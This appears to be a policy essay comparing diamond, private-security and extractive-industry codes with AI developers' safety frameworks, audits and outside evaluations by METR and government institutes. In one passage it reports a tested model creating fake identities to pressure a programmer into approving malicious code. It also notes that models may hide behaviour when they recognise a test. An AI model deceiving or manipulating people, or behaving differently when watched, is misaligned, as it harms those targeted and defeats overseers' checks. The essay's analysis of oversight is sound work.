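The export ban had some effect, since Zimbabwe accepted a monitor and outside inspections to get it lifted. But in November 2011 a mine counted as "compliant" if it had adequate security and records that let an official trace a stone to the point of export, even if the army had shot people to take the mine over.

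### A veto for every participant

Campaign groups have wanted a wider definition ever since, and the diamond industry has come to agree. The World Diamond Council, which represents the industry in the Kimberley Process, thought agreement was close in 2019 after a three-year review, but that year's plenary in New Delhi failed to reach consensus. In 2022 the Council's president told delegates in Botswana that another failure was "not an option", as IDEX Online's *WDC Chief* recalls, but they again failed to reach consensus.

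By then Russia had invaded Ukraine. The Russian state is the largest shareholder in Alrosa, which mines nearly all of the country's diamonds, so diamond revenue helps fund the government fighting the war. The diamonds still do not count as conflict diamonds under the Kimberley definition, because the Russian army is not a rebel movement. Reuters reported in June 2022 that Russia, with support from Belarus, Mali and others, had opposed even putting the subject on the agenda.

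A compromise seemed possible in May 2025, when the African Diamond Producers Association, which represents 15 countries, proposed new wording. The World Diamond Council called it a "significant breakthrough", according to Krawitz's *How to define conflict diamonds?* That November, the plenary met in Dubai for five days but could not agree on whether the definition should cover state forces. IDEX Online's *Sunk* (2025) reports that Australia, Canada, Switzerland, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the European Union wanted it to. Many African producers replied that this would politicise the scheme and undermine their sovereignty.

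Those at the meeting disagreed about who was to blame for the failure to agree on a new definition of conflict diamonds. The World Diamond Council blamed a small number of participants, according to *Kimberley Process fails to reach consensus on redefinition of conflict diamonds* (Parker, 2025). The Civil Society Coalition, which represents campaign groups at Kimberley, said that vetoes came from all sides. The Emirati chair said in *Closing Remarks by KP Chair* (Bin Sulayem, 2025) that 30 participants had supported a new definition.

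Thirty is exactly half of Kimberley's 60 participants, counting the European Union as one, so a simple majority vote might have failed too. The Coalition's account also suggests that each side preferred the 2003 text to the other side's replacement. If so, the consensus rule has preserved wording that few participants would choose today.

The 2026 plenary, again in New Delhi, went no better. On 30 November the World Diamond Council's new president, Ronnie VanderLinden, asked for "a decision on two words" instead of another three years of talks. By 4 December participants had not reached one, and VanderLinden said the Council would ask Ghana, the next chair, to take up the matter. The Coalition complained that participants could not even agree whether to acknowledge concerns about diamonds and Russia's war.

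Consensus works well enough when no participant stands to lose much. IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026) lists four administrative decisions that the same meeting did adopt, including a budget for the secretariat, its funding until 2029 and the choice of Armenia to chair the scheme in 2028.

The scheme needs nearly every diamond-trading country as a member, and the veto helps keep them in. If a majority could redefine conflict diamonds to include Russian stones, Russia might leave and take with it a large share of world production and any customers willing to follow. Governments that distrust each other joined partly because nobody could outvote them. But the veto also lets a government accused of abuse block any change that would make the rule cover that abuse.

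### Codes with several authors

ICoCA has found a middle way. All its members are bound by the same code, which the association last amended in 2021. A security company that dislikes the rule on firing at vehicles cannot write itself a looser one. Companies hold four of the twelve board seats, so even if they all vote together, they need at least three votes from governments or campaign groups for a bare majority. No single company can block the others.

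Sharing control of a code does not guarantee that it will be strict. Campaign groups sat on ICoCA's board throughout the years when it repeatedly postponed its certification deadline. But the companies could not have moved the deadline on their own, and the campaign groups, which had the most reason to object, had a chance to do so.

The Voluntary Principles also depend on agreement among the three pillars, but there have been fewer fights over their wording because the text is so general. General wording is easier for governments, oil companies and campaigners to accept, but it is also harder to break. If a mining company's managers discuss how soldiers might misuse its trucks and then lend them anyway, it is hard to show that they broke the Principles. The members have largely left the 2000 text alone and worked on the conditions of membership instead.

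### AI developers amend their own frameworks

The only common code for AI developers is the short Seoul text, which leaves each company to set its own thresholds and safeguards. The risks covered therefore vary by company. OpenAI's December 2023 framework tracked the risk that a model could be dangerously persuasive. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped that category and said it would deal with the problem by other means. Five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework. Both companies could comply fully with their own frameworks while testing for different dangers.

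Anthropic published the first such framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and keeps the fullest record of changes. The list below comes from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). "ASL-3" is a set of protections for models that could seriously help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

| Date and version | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 (2.0) | Full reassessment after three months of improvements to a model | After six months |
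| March 2025 (2.1) | Define the tests for the next safety level by the time a model reaches the current one | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards move up a level |
| May 2025 (2.2) | ASL-3 security need not stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | It need not stop any sophisticated insider, or any insider working for a state |
| February 2026 (3.0) | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Company plans, plus recommendations for the whole industry |
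| April 2026 (3.2) | No formal role for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in outside review | The trust can request outside review and must approve the reviewers |
| July 2026 (3.4) | All staff with regular clearance receive unredacted risk reports | At least 200 employees do |

Most of these changes loosened something, though the one in April 2026 tightened the policy, and version 3.0 also introduced regular risk reports.

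The largest change came in February 2026 with Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. It could deploy or even store a model only if the model was well short of the danger thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. Version 3.0 separates the plans Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its rivals do from a more demanding list of measures the whole industry should take. Anthropic writes of these measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

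Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what every developer does. It says that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". It therefore dropped the older promise before the promise had forced it to fall behind.

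Two conditional promises to delay remain. Anthropic will delay if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will also delay if necessary to match its competitors' safeguards, provided that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety. Neither promise covers a close race against a reckless rival, when the temptation to cut corners is probably greatest. In that case the policy says only that Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause. The Seoul promise to hold back a model that no safeguard can make acceptable has no exception based on what rivals do.

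OpenAI had added its own exception in April 2025, which lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's. These conditions are better than none, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

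Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. In the February version, the company recommended a level of security against theft for each dangerous capability, but warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In the September version, it added the manipulation threshold and extended safety reviews to some models that it uses only internally.

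### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met one of its own thresholds, the one for AI that speeds up AI research. That speed-up could bring on every other danger too fast for safeguards to keep up.

Anthropic had revised the policy several times in the preceding months. Until February the threshold was lower, and a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher would reach it. On 10 February Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold but that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later version 3.0 replaced the whole scheme. The threshold is now met if a model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automated research.

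Doubling here means two years' progress in one. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective scale, counting both extra computing power and better algorithms, a doubled year brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The July revision added that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI. For example, if AI tools doubled the pace of research while a chip shortage halved it, overall progress would look ordinary and the threshold would not be met. Anthropic argues that the threshold should mark the start of runaway acceleration, which a steady trend doesn't show.

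The revision took effect on 8 July. In its next risk report, which covered its models as of 15 July, Anthropic put the acceleration below the threshold. However, the outside evaluator METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed it.

The announcement came in paperwork for Anthropic's stock market listing. On 2 November the company told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold by itself. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared the filings and found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

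Anthropic deserves some credit for this. Its policy lets it act on what it expects as well as what it observes, so it did not have to wait for results that would arrive only after the research had sped up. But much of its forecasting evidence is not public, and Anthropic does not say in the filing which future models it has in mind.

Meeting the threshold does not stop anything under the policy. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, systematic tests for dangerous goals in its models, and attacks on its own safeguards that work better than attacks by its paid outside testers. The security projects had started by April, and Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had reached the target for attacking its biological weapons safeguards in October.

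The stronger duties, including mandatory outside review of a heavily redacted risk report, apply once Anthropic concludes that a particular model has crossed the threshold. It is unclear when those duties begin, because the November determination is based on future models.

The delay that did follow was a separate decision. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes principles for a law and describes voluntary first steps towards them. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also introduced a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

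These steps take Anthropic time, so they are more than compliance on paper. But they are not yet rules. Amodei hopes to "formalize" them over time, and until then Anthropic can drop them without amending its policy. Anthropic may also amend the policy again. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) that Anthropic told investors it was considering changes to keep frontier development under human control.

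### Telling a correction from a retreat

Developers wrote their first frameworks with little evidence to guide them, and some of the early rules were bad. Anthropic's original policy called for a sixfold margin between the models it tested and the point at which models become dangerous. A year later, Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence. It had also found that requiring tests every three months led staff to test often rather than thoroughly. A company that could never change such rules would waste effort on them or quietly ignore them. The Kimberley Process has kept its definition of conflict diamonds for more than twenty years, and few people think the definition has benefited from staying the same.

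Honesty is another argument for revision. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that a developer does better to admit its limits than to keep commitments it will not follow, although it notes a risk that others will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who helped devise these policies, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. On this view, outsiders had thought the policy was more binding than it was.

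But the same author explains that these policies were meant to force developers to act. If a company may not train a more capable model until it improves its security, its managers have a strong reason to do so. That reason weakens once they know they can rewrite the rule when the deadline arrives.

The timing of some changes gives grounds for suspicion. Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late and then doubled the interval between rounds. It narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025 and eight days later released Claude Opus 4, the first model it put under that standard. Anthropic gave reasons both times, and they may well be good, but a company trying to escape a commitment would also give reasons.

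Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic should not set the pace of AI development, even if the concern behind Amodei's call for a slowdown is sincere, because the company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

Advance notice would help to separate corrections of bad rules from changes made to let a failing model pass. Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its rules on or before the day it takes effect, which can mean no notice. A developer could instead promise to judge each model by the rules in force when its training began. It could still correct a bad rule, but the new rule would not apply to a model that was about to fail the old one.

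Published reasons are more common. The Seoul text calls for them, California now requires large developers to publicly justify material changes, and Anthropic's changelog is detailed enough for outsiders to dispute. Published reasons are least useful when the evidence is secret, as with the forecasts behind the November determination.

AI frameworks lack the safeguard of requiring outside consent to changes. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them. The board must first consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, but it does not need the trust's agreement. None of the three developers gives governments or campaign groups a vote. ICoCA gives these groups two-thirds of its board seats, and it was still able to change its rules when they proved unworkable.

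The Kimberley Process makes it as hard to tighten a rule as to loosen one, while the AI frameworks make both easy. A developer could instead let itself tighten a rule immediately but require notice and an outside vote to loosen it. Anthropic has a weak version of this for its safety roadmap, where it says it will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal simply because it cannot reach it, though Anthropic itself decides whether that was the reason.

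## Audits, peer review and self-reporting

Someone has to check whether a company follows a rule, even if the rule is strict and the company cannot quietly loosen it. Private security firms hire auditors, governments in the Kimberley Process inspect one another, and oil and mining companies mostly report on themselves. AI developers publish documents about their own models and have recently begun to let a few outsiders see the evidence behind those documents. Most of these checkers rely on written accounts of conduct, though some observe it directly.

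| Check | Who checks | Who pays | How far it reaches | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit to PSC.1 or ISO 18788 | A certification firm | The company under audit | Mostly documents, with interviews and a sample of sites | The fact that the company passed |
| ICoCA self-assessment | The company, then ICoCA staff | The company and ICoCA | Documents | Totals for all companies |
| ICoCA field review | ICoCA staff | ICoCA | Conduct, for a few days | A short summary |
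| Kimberley review visit | Officials from other countries, with industry and campaigners | Mostly the reviewers' own governments and organisations | Mines, offices and records | Some of the reports |
| Voluntary Principles annual report | Other members | The company | Documents | Whatever the company publishes |
| Government testing of AI models | A state institute | Taxpayers | The model's conduct, but not the developer's | Selected results |
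| METR's work at Anthropic | A nonprofit | METR's donors | Internal data and interviews | A report with Anthropic's redactions |

### How a security company gets its certificate

Suppose a firm with 800 guards in Kenya wants ICoCA certification because a mining client now asks for it. The firm must first pass an audit against one of the standards listed in ICoCA's *Certification*. PSC.1 is an American standard published in 2012 by the security industry body ASIS, ISO 18788 is an international standard developed from it, and ISO 28007 covers armed guards on ships. To meet PSC.1 or ISO 18788, which are management standards, the firm needs procedures for assessing risks to local people, vetting guards, controlling weapons and recording incidents, and it must show that it uses them.

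The firm chooses a certification company and pays it. The auditors normally review the firm's policies first, to see whether it is ready, and then visit its headquarters and a sample of sites. They might look through twenty guards' files for proof of a background check and a weapons course. If three files lack the course, the firm has to train those guards and explain how it will avoid the gap in future. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit in each year between.

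An audit like this checks a little more than the paperwork. An auditor can ask a guard when he may use force and learn that he doesn't know. But the firm usually knows when the auditors are coming, and guards are unlikely to beat anyone while auditors are present.

ICoCA considers these standards to meet only part of the Code, so it adds its own requirements. MacLeod and van Amstel (2022), in *Private Military and Security Companies and Gendered Human Rights Challenges*, noted that in October 2021 ICoCA's website did not list the specific requirements. A client at that time could not look up what ICoCA's certificate required beyond the auditor's.

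Every company in the association, certified or not, must also complete a self-assessment each year. In 2021, 94 of 98 companies did so, and the other four had already announced that they were leaving. ICoCA's *2021 Company Self-Assessment* found that one company in five had no process for assessing its effects on human rights. Some of the others had misunderstood the exercise and studied how human rights problems might affect the company. Several had good policies that existed only in English, which neither their guards nor the people living nearby commonly spoke. A significant proportion of the companies that used subcontractors did not apply their vetting rules to them. ICoCA typically sent each company four to eight points to improve, and about half of the companies then discussed them with ICoCA staff.

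Many companies also reported that they had received no incident reports all year. ICoCA thought it more likely that their reporting systems had failed than that nothing had happened. This is a serious problem for any scheme that relies on self-reporting, because a company that logs incidents honestly looks worse than one whose guards have learned not to record them. ICoCA judged the companies' answers broadly accurate, but its staff in Geneva can check a written policy far more easily than an empty log.

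### What certified companies publish

Researchers have twice examined how much these certificates mean. In *Certifying Private Security Companies*, MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt (2019) used interviews, public data and their own observations as participants to assess whether audits lead companies to accept respect for human rights as their own responsibility. They concluded that, unless certification and oversight include specific assurance measures, companies may never do so, and compliance may even get worse. This is an informed judgement by insiders, who did not measure how guards behaved.

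MacLeod and van Amstel then examined the public documents of all 34 companies that ICoCA had certified by January 2021. They chose certified companies because these ought to be the most compliant. They had planned a detailed study of how the companies dealt with harm to women and with discrimination, but the documents were too thin to support it:

- Eight companies published no human rights documents at all.
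- Three more published some documents but no human rights policy.
- Seven had no grievance mechanism.
- Only 13 mentioned sexual exploitation or sexual violence, a subject to which the Code gives its own paragraph.

About a third of the certified companies had no public human rights policy. This was especially common among the most recently certified companies, which suggests that auditors were not becoming stricter.

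A company may have a policy without publishing it. In ICoCA's self-assessment for 2021, every company reported having a human rights policy, but only slightly more than half published it. A company with no complaints form on its website may send staff to villages to hear complaints in person, a practice MacLeod and van Amstel did not examine. A company may also publish an excellent policy that its guards have never read. Public documents cannot show how often guards hurt people, whether or not the company is certified.

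Researchers can show that auditors missed things. PSC.1 and ISO 18788 both require complaint procedures to minimise obstacles such as language and fear of reprisal. Many of the procedures that MacLeod and van Amstel found consisted of little more than an email address, and some of the links were dead. They reasonably asked why the certification firms and ICoCA had passed these procedures.

### When the audited company pays the auditor

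The auditor's fee may be part of the answer, because a certification firm that fails too many clients risks losing them to a more lenient competitor. No good experiment has tested this in private security, but Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran one with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. They published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

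Gujarat had long required factories with a high potential for pollution to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the bill, and the auditor measured its emissions and sent the readings to the regulator. For the experiment, the researchers took 473 factories and moved about half of them, chosen at random, to a different system for two years. They changed four things:

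1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the factory no longer paid.
3. A separate team returned to some factories to repeat the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from chimneys, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and became more truthful only at the factories under the new one, so the improvement came from the rules rather than from better auditors.

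The factories under the new system also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary), with the worst polluters making the largest cuts. Honest audits therefore changed how factories behaved as well as what was reported, presumably because the regulator reading the audits could fine or close a factory.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the fee mattered by itself. Its auditors also measured chimneys, which a second team can measure again the following week, whereas a second team checking a report of a beating cannot observe the beating itself. Even so, most of the design would transfer to private security. ICoCA already collects dues from companies and could pay auditors from a common pool, assign them at random, and send a second team to a few sites without warning.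 It could not fill the regulator's role, because its harshest penalty is ending a company's membership.

### Three days at North Mara

ICoCA's field reviews give more direct evidence of conduct than its certificates do, because its own staff visit a site and talk to people there. In December 2024 they went to North Mara, a gold mine in northern Tanzania run by the Canadian company Barrick. The mine's guards work for SGA Tanzania, part of a group that ICoCA has certified. The police step in when the guards cannot deal with intruders.

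United Nations human rights experts had written to Barrick that April about alleged killings, torture and sexual abuse by security forces and private contractors. According to Engineering News' *Allegations of human rights abuses 'unfounded', Barrick Gold tells UNHRC*, the letter listed 12 deaths allegedly connected with security forces assigned to the mine. Barrick called the allegations "misdirected, unfounded". The letter named SGA, but ICoCA could not tell exactly what the experts were accusing SGA of.

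ICoCA's staff interviewed campaign groups, then spent three days at the site, where they met guards, managers, residents and the regional police commander. ICoCA's *Summary Report of Field-Based Review* (2024) found no evidence that SGA was breaking the Code and no credible evidence that it had taken part in abuses. SGA's guards at the mine carry no guns or batons and have orders to disengage from confrontations. If an intruder ignores them or threatens violence, they call the police, who take over.

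The review stopped at that point because ICoCA's remit did not cover the police. Campaign groups' reports of violence at North Mara mostly concern what the police do next. *Barrick's Tanzania Gold Mine One of the Deadliest in Africa* (2022), by the British corporate watchdog RAID, reports 77 people killed and 304 wounded, including six killed since Barrick took over operational control in September 2019. RAID attributes the recent violence to police assigned to the mine. *Reported Violence against Indigenous Kuria by Mine Police* (Coumans 2024), written for the campaign group MiningWatch Canada, collects further accounts from 2023 and 2024. Both publications predate ICoCA's visit, and neither contradicts its findings about SGA, since a guard can follow the Code exactly and still call a police officer who shoots someone.

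The Code forbids a company from knowingly taking a contract if carrying it out would directly and materially conflict with human rights law. ICoCA found no such conflict in SGA's contract. This is harder to accept than its other conclusions, because SGA's work at the mine includes calling the police, and ICoCA had not investigated what the police did when they arrived. ICoCA also credited Barrick with improving relations with local people, partly on the basis of a community meeting and what ICoCA's staff saw as they drove through nearby villages. It then forecast that security incidents would very probably keep falling over several years, though its three-day visit provided little evidence for this.

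SGA and Barrick received a more detailed report with recommendations, while everyone else got a two-page summary. ICoCA has promised a follow-up visit. It also plans to publish more about its monitoring, according to its *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025). The annual report lists seven "active compliance concerns" for 2025 but doesn't name any company or describe the concerns.

Barrick belongs to the Voluntary Principles, which cover a mine's dealings with the police but have no auditors. The audited code at this Barrick mine leaves out the police, so neither code provides an audit of how the mine deals with them.

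### The Voluntary Principles and the argument over outside assurance

Companies in the Voluntary Principles report on themselves every year. The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Governance Rules* (2023) define the annual report as a description of a member's "efforts to implement" the Principles. A mining company can meet that definition by describing how it trained 400 soldiers in human rights law, without saying whether any of them later shot a villager. The other members see the report, but the public sees only what the company decides to publish.

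Campaign groups argued for years that an outside assessor should visit the sites, interview people who live nearby and report to all the members. Companies worried about the cost and about handing evidence to people who might sue them. They also doubted that one standard could fit both a pipeline in Colombia and a mine in Ghana. Amnesty International and Oxfam America left over this dispute. The remaining members settled on what they called verification, which largely means that a company presents its own work to the other members and takes questions. Some companies pay outside assessors anyway and publish a summary.

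The voting rules help explain why the companies' view prevailed. If members of the Voluntary Principles Initiative cannot reach consensus, a proposal needs the support of at least 75% of those present in each pillar (governments, companies and campaign groups). If 20 companies attend a meeting, six of them can block a proposal for compulsory audits even if every government and campaign group supports it.

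Questions from other members have some value, since a security manager at one oil company will often notice when another company's account sounds wrong. But the managers are judging an account the company wrote, without having visited the village themselves.

### How Kimberley governments check one another

Kimberley participants agreed on a peer review system in late 2003, within a year of the scheme's launch. A country invites a team, usually officials from several other participants with one person from the diamond industry and one from a campaign group. The team spends several days visiting the ministry, the export office and some mines, and tracing a few shipments through the records, then writes recommendations. Most participants have hosted at least one visit. If there are credible signs that a country is seriously breaking the rules, the scheme can send a review mission instead, as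 it did to the Republic of Congo in 2004 and Zimbabwe in 2009.

The Zimbabwe mission learned more about conduct than any certificate could show. Its leader, the Liberian deputy minister Kpandel Fayia, told Zimbabwean officials that the team had interviewed dozens of victims and seen scars from dog bites and batons. But the scheme could not act on this part of the evidence because its definition of conflict diamonds left out soldiers.

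No one pays these reviewers to be lenient, but an official who writes a harsh report on another country this year may have to host reviewers from that country next year. The scheme's trade statistics depend less on goodwill. Suppose one country records exporting 100,000 carats to another, which records importing 130,000 carats from it. Either someone has made a mistake or 30,000 carats arrived on certificates that the exporting government did not record, perhaps because they were forged. To hide the extra diamonds, a smuggler would have to falsify the records in both countries.

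Analysts can also compare a country's exports with what its mines could plausibly produce, which is how the Republic of Congo was caught. Neither comparison detects a smuggler who takes small quantities of stones into a country with real mines and registers them there as local production. Trade figures also cover only carats and dollars, not how the miners were treated.

AI developers do not yet face a check of this kind, in which two parties with different interests record the same event. One could compare a developer's account of its training runs with its cloud provider's records of the computing power used. That would not work for Google, which is its own cloud provider.

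### System cards, risk reports and government testing

The main form of self-report in AI is the system card, a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe how it tested the model and what it found. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it makes a case for how dangerous all its models together are on a given date. Anthropic chooses the evidence, as an oil company does in its annual report under the Voluntary Principles, but it publishes far more evidence, in enough detail for outsiders to dispute it. The commentator Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust may ask for an outside review of a risk report but had not done so for the August 2026 edition.

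Government institutes in Britain and the United States test some models before release, under voluntary agreements with the developers. Taxpayers fund the institutes, so they don't depend on developers' fees. In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that publicly known attacks could get past its safeguards in most cases. Anthropic released the model in October. The institutes, which had no power to delay the release, published their findings in November.

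This kind of testing examines conduct directly, in a way that auditors of security guards cannot. In one British test in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real programmer into approving malicious code, according to a summary that accompanies Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. A tester can run a model through the same scenario as many times as the budget allows, whereas ICoCA cannot repeatedly stage a riot to see how often a guard fires. The main complication is that a model may recognise a test and behave better during it, as a guard does when an auditor is present.

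These testers observe the model's behavior, but safety commitments are promises about what the developer will do. To tell whether the developer kept them, a tester needs access to the company as well as the model.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has had the most access of any outside organization so far. It published several assessments of Anthropic in 2026, each on different terms.

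In March, METR reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) thought the report mostly presented the evidence clearly, but found weak reasoning in several places. It disagreed with Anthropic mainly about the alignment assessment, the set of tests meant to reveal whether a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR thought the tests might be less sensitive than Anthropic believed, because a model that knows it is being tested can hide the behaviour the testers are looking for.

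METR had also begun a pilot study in February to assess how likely the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally were to start running outside the company's control. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR was able to state that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the risk of models automating AI research, and judged that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic prepared revisions in May in response, and METR then published an updated review that took them into account. A reader of the public report could not have done the same review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what the reviewers had seen, including five passages missing from the public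 version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR did not say whether Anthropic was right to withhold evidence from the public.

The terms were worse for a smaller review in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could redact or veto the review. Anthropic did neither, but the public cannot know whether a company with a veto has used it on other reviews.

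METR's most thorough assessment appeared on 5 November. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed the company's staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on training, benchmarks and the use of AI in research. The work took roughly half a person-year, compared with ICoCA's three days at North Mara. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

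METR estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. It used an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, and compared the score's growth rate since October 2025 with its growth rate over the previous year and a half. METR estimated that the score was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

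Readers can argue about the index because METR was allowed to publish it, but METR found other evidence more persuasive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this was because the information could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny lists the redacted material as intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation but regretted losing the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help show whether the acceleration can continue.

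The reason for the redactions is plausible, because a method that doubles one company's pace could also double a careless competitor's. But a company could give the same reason to hide embarrassing evidence, and the public has only METR's account to judge which was the case. METR did at least have the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. ICoCA's summary of the North Mara review includes no comparable account of what the full report contains.

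METR's access was most valuable where Anthropic's public and private documents differed. Anthropic stated in the public version of its August risk report that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa 2026) describes the private version as less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at two.

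METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, even though they might already have crossed the threshold. METR may not deserve the credit for Anthropic's announcement five days later, because the company had warned investors before METR published. But Anthropic must have seen drafts of METR's work by then to redact them.

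As part of the assessment, METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. This was the part of the plan closest to an audit of the company's conduct, because it would have compared how much computing power Anthropic uses for safety with what it says about its priorities.

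### Proposals for auditing AI developers

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to do this with METR. It also noted that the companies that signed a recent White House accord had pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

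Under the new arrangement, six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal tools, Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic has given up its veto and may demand redactions only in narrow categories that it defines in advance, such as customer data and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are a clear improvement on those of the November assessment, for which Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public.

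Anthropic compares the scheme to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank cannot remove its examiners, while Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it is checking. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. One member of the November team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

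The November assessment publicly contradicted Anthropic on a question that mattered to investors, which is some evidence against the charge that METR is too friendly. Gyges has a stronger case about authority. The Gujarat experiment removed the auditor's fear of losing a fee. METR takes no fee, but it could lose future access to companies, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledges this could happen if it criticises redactions.

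Anthropic says independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It has also engaged SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture. In late 2025 Accenture and Anthropic formed a joint business group to sell services built on Claude, which is at least in tension with Anthropic's standard for independence.

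Other proposals address what an audit should establish. Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). At the lowest, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, auditors check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. Customers would learn more from a stated level than from the word "audited", which could currently describe either METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic or a few hours spent reading a system card.

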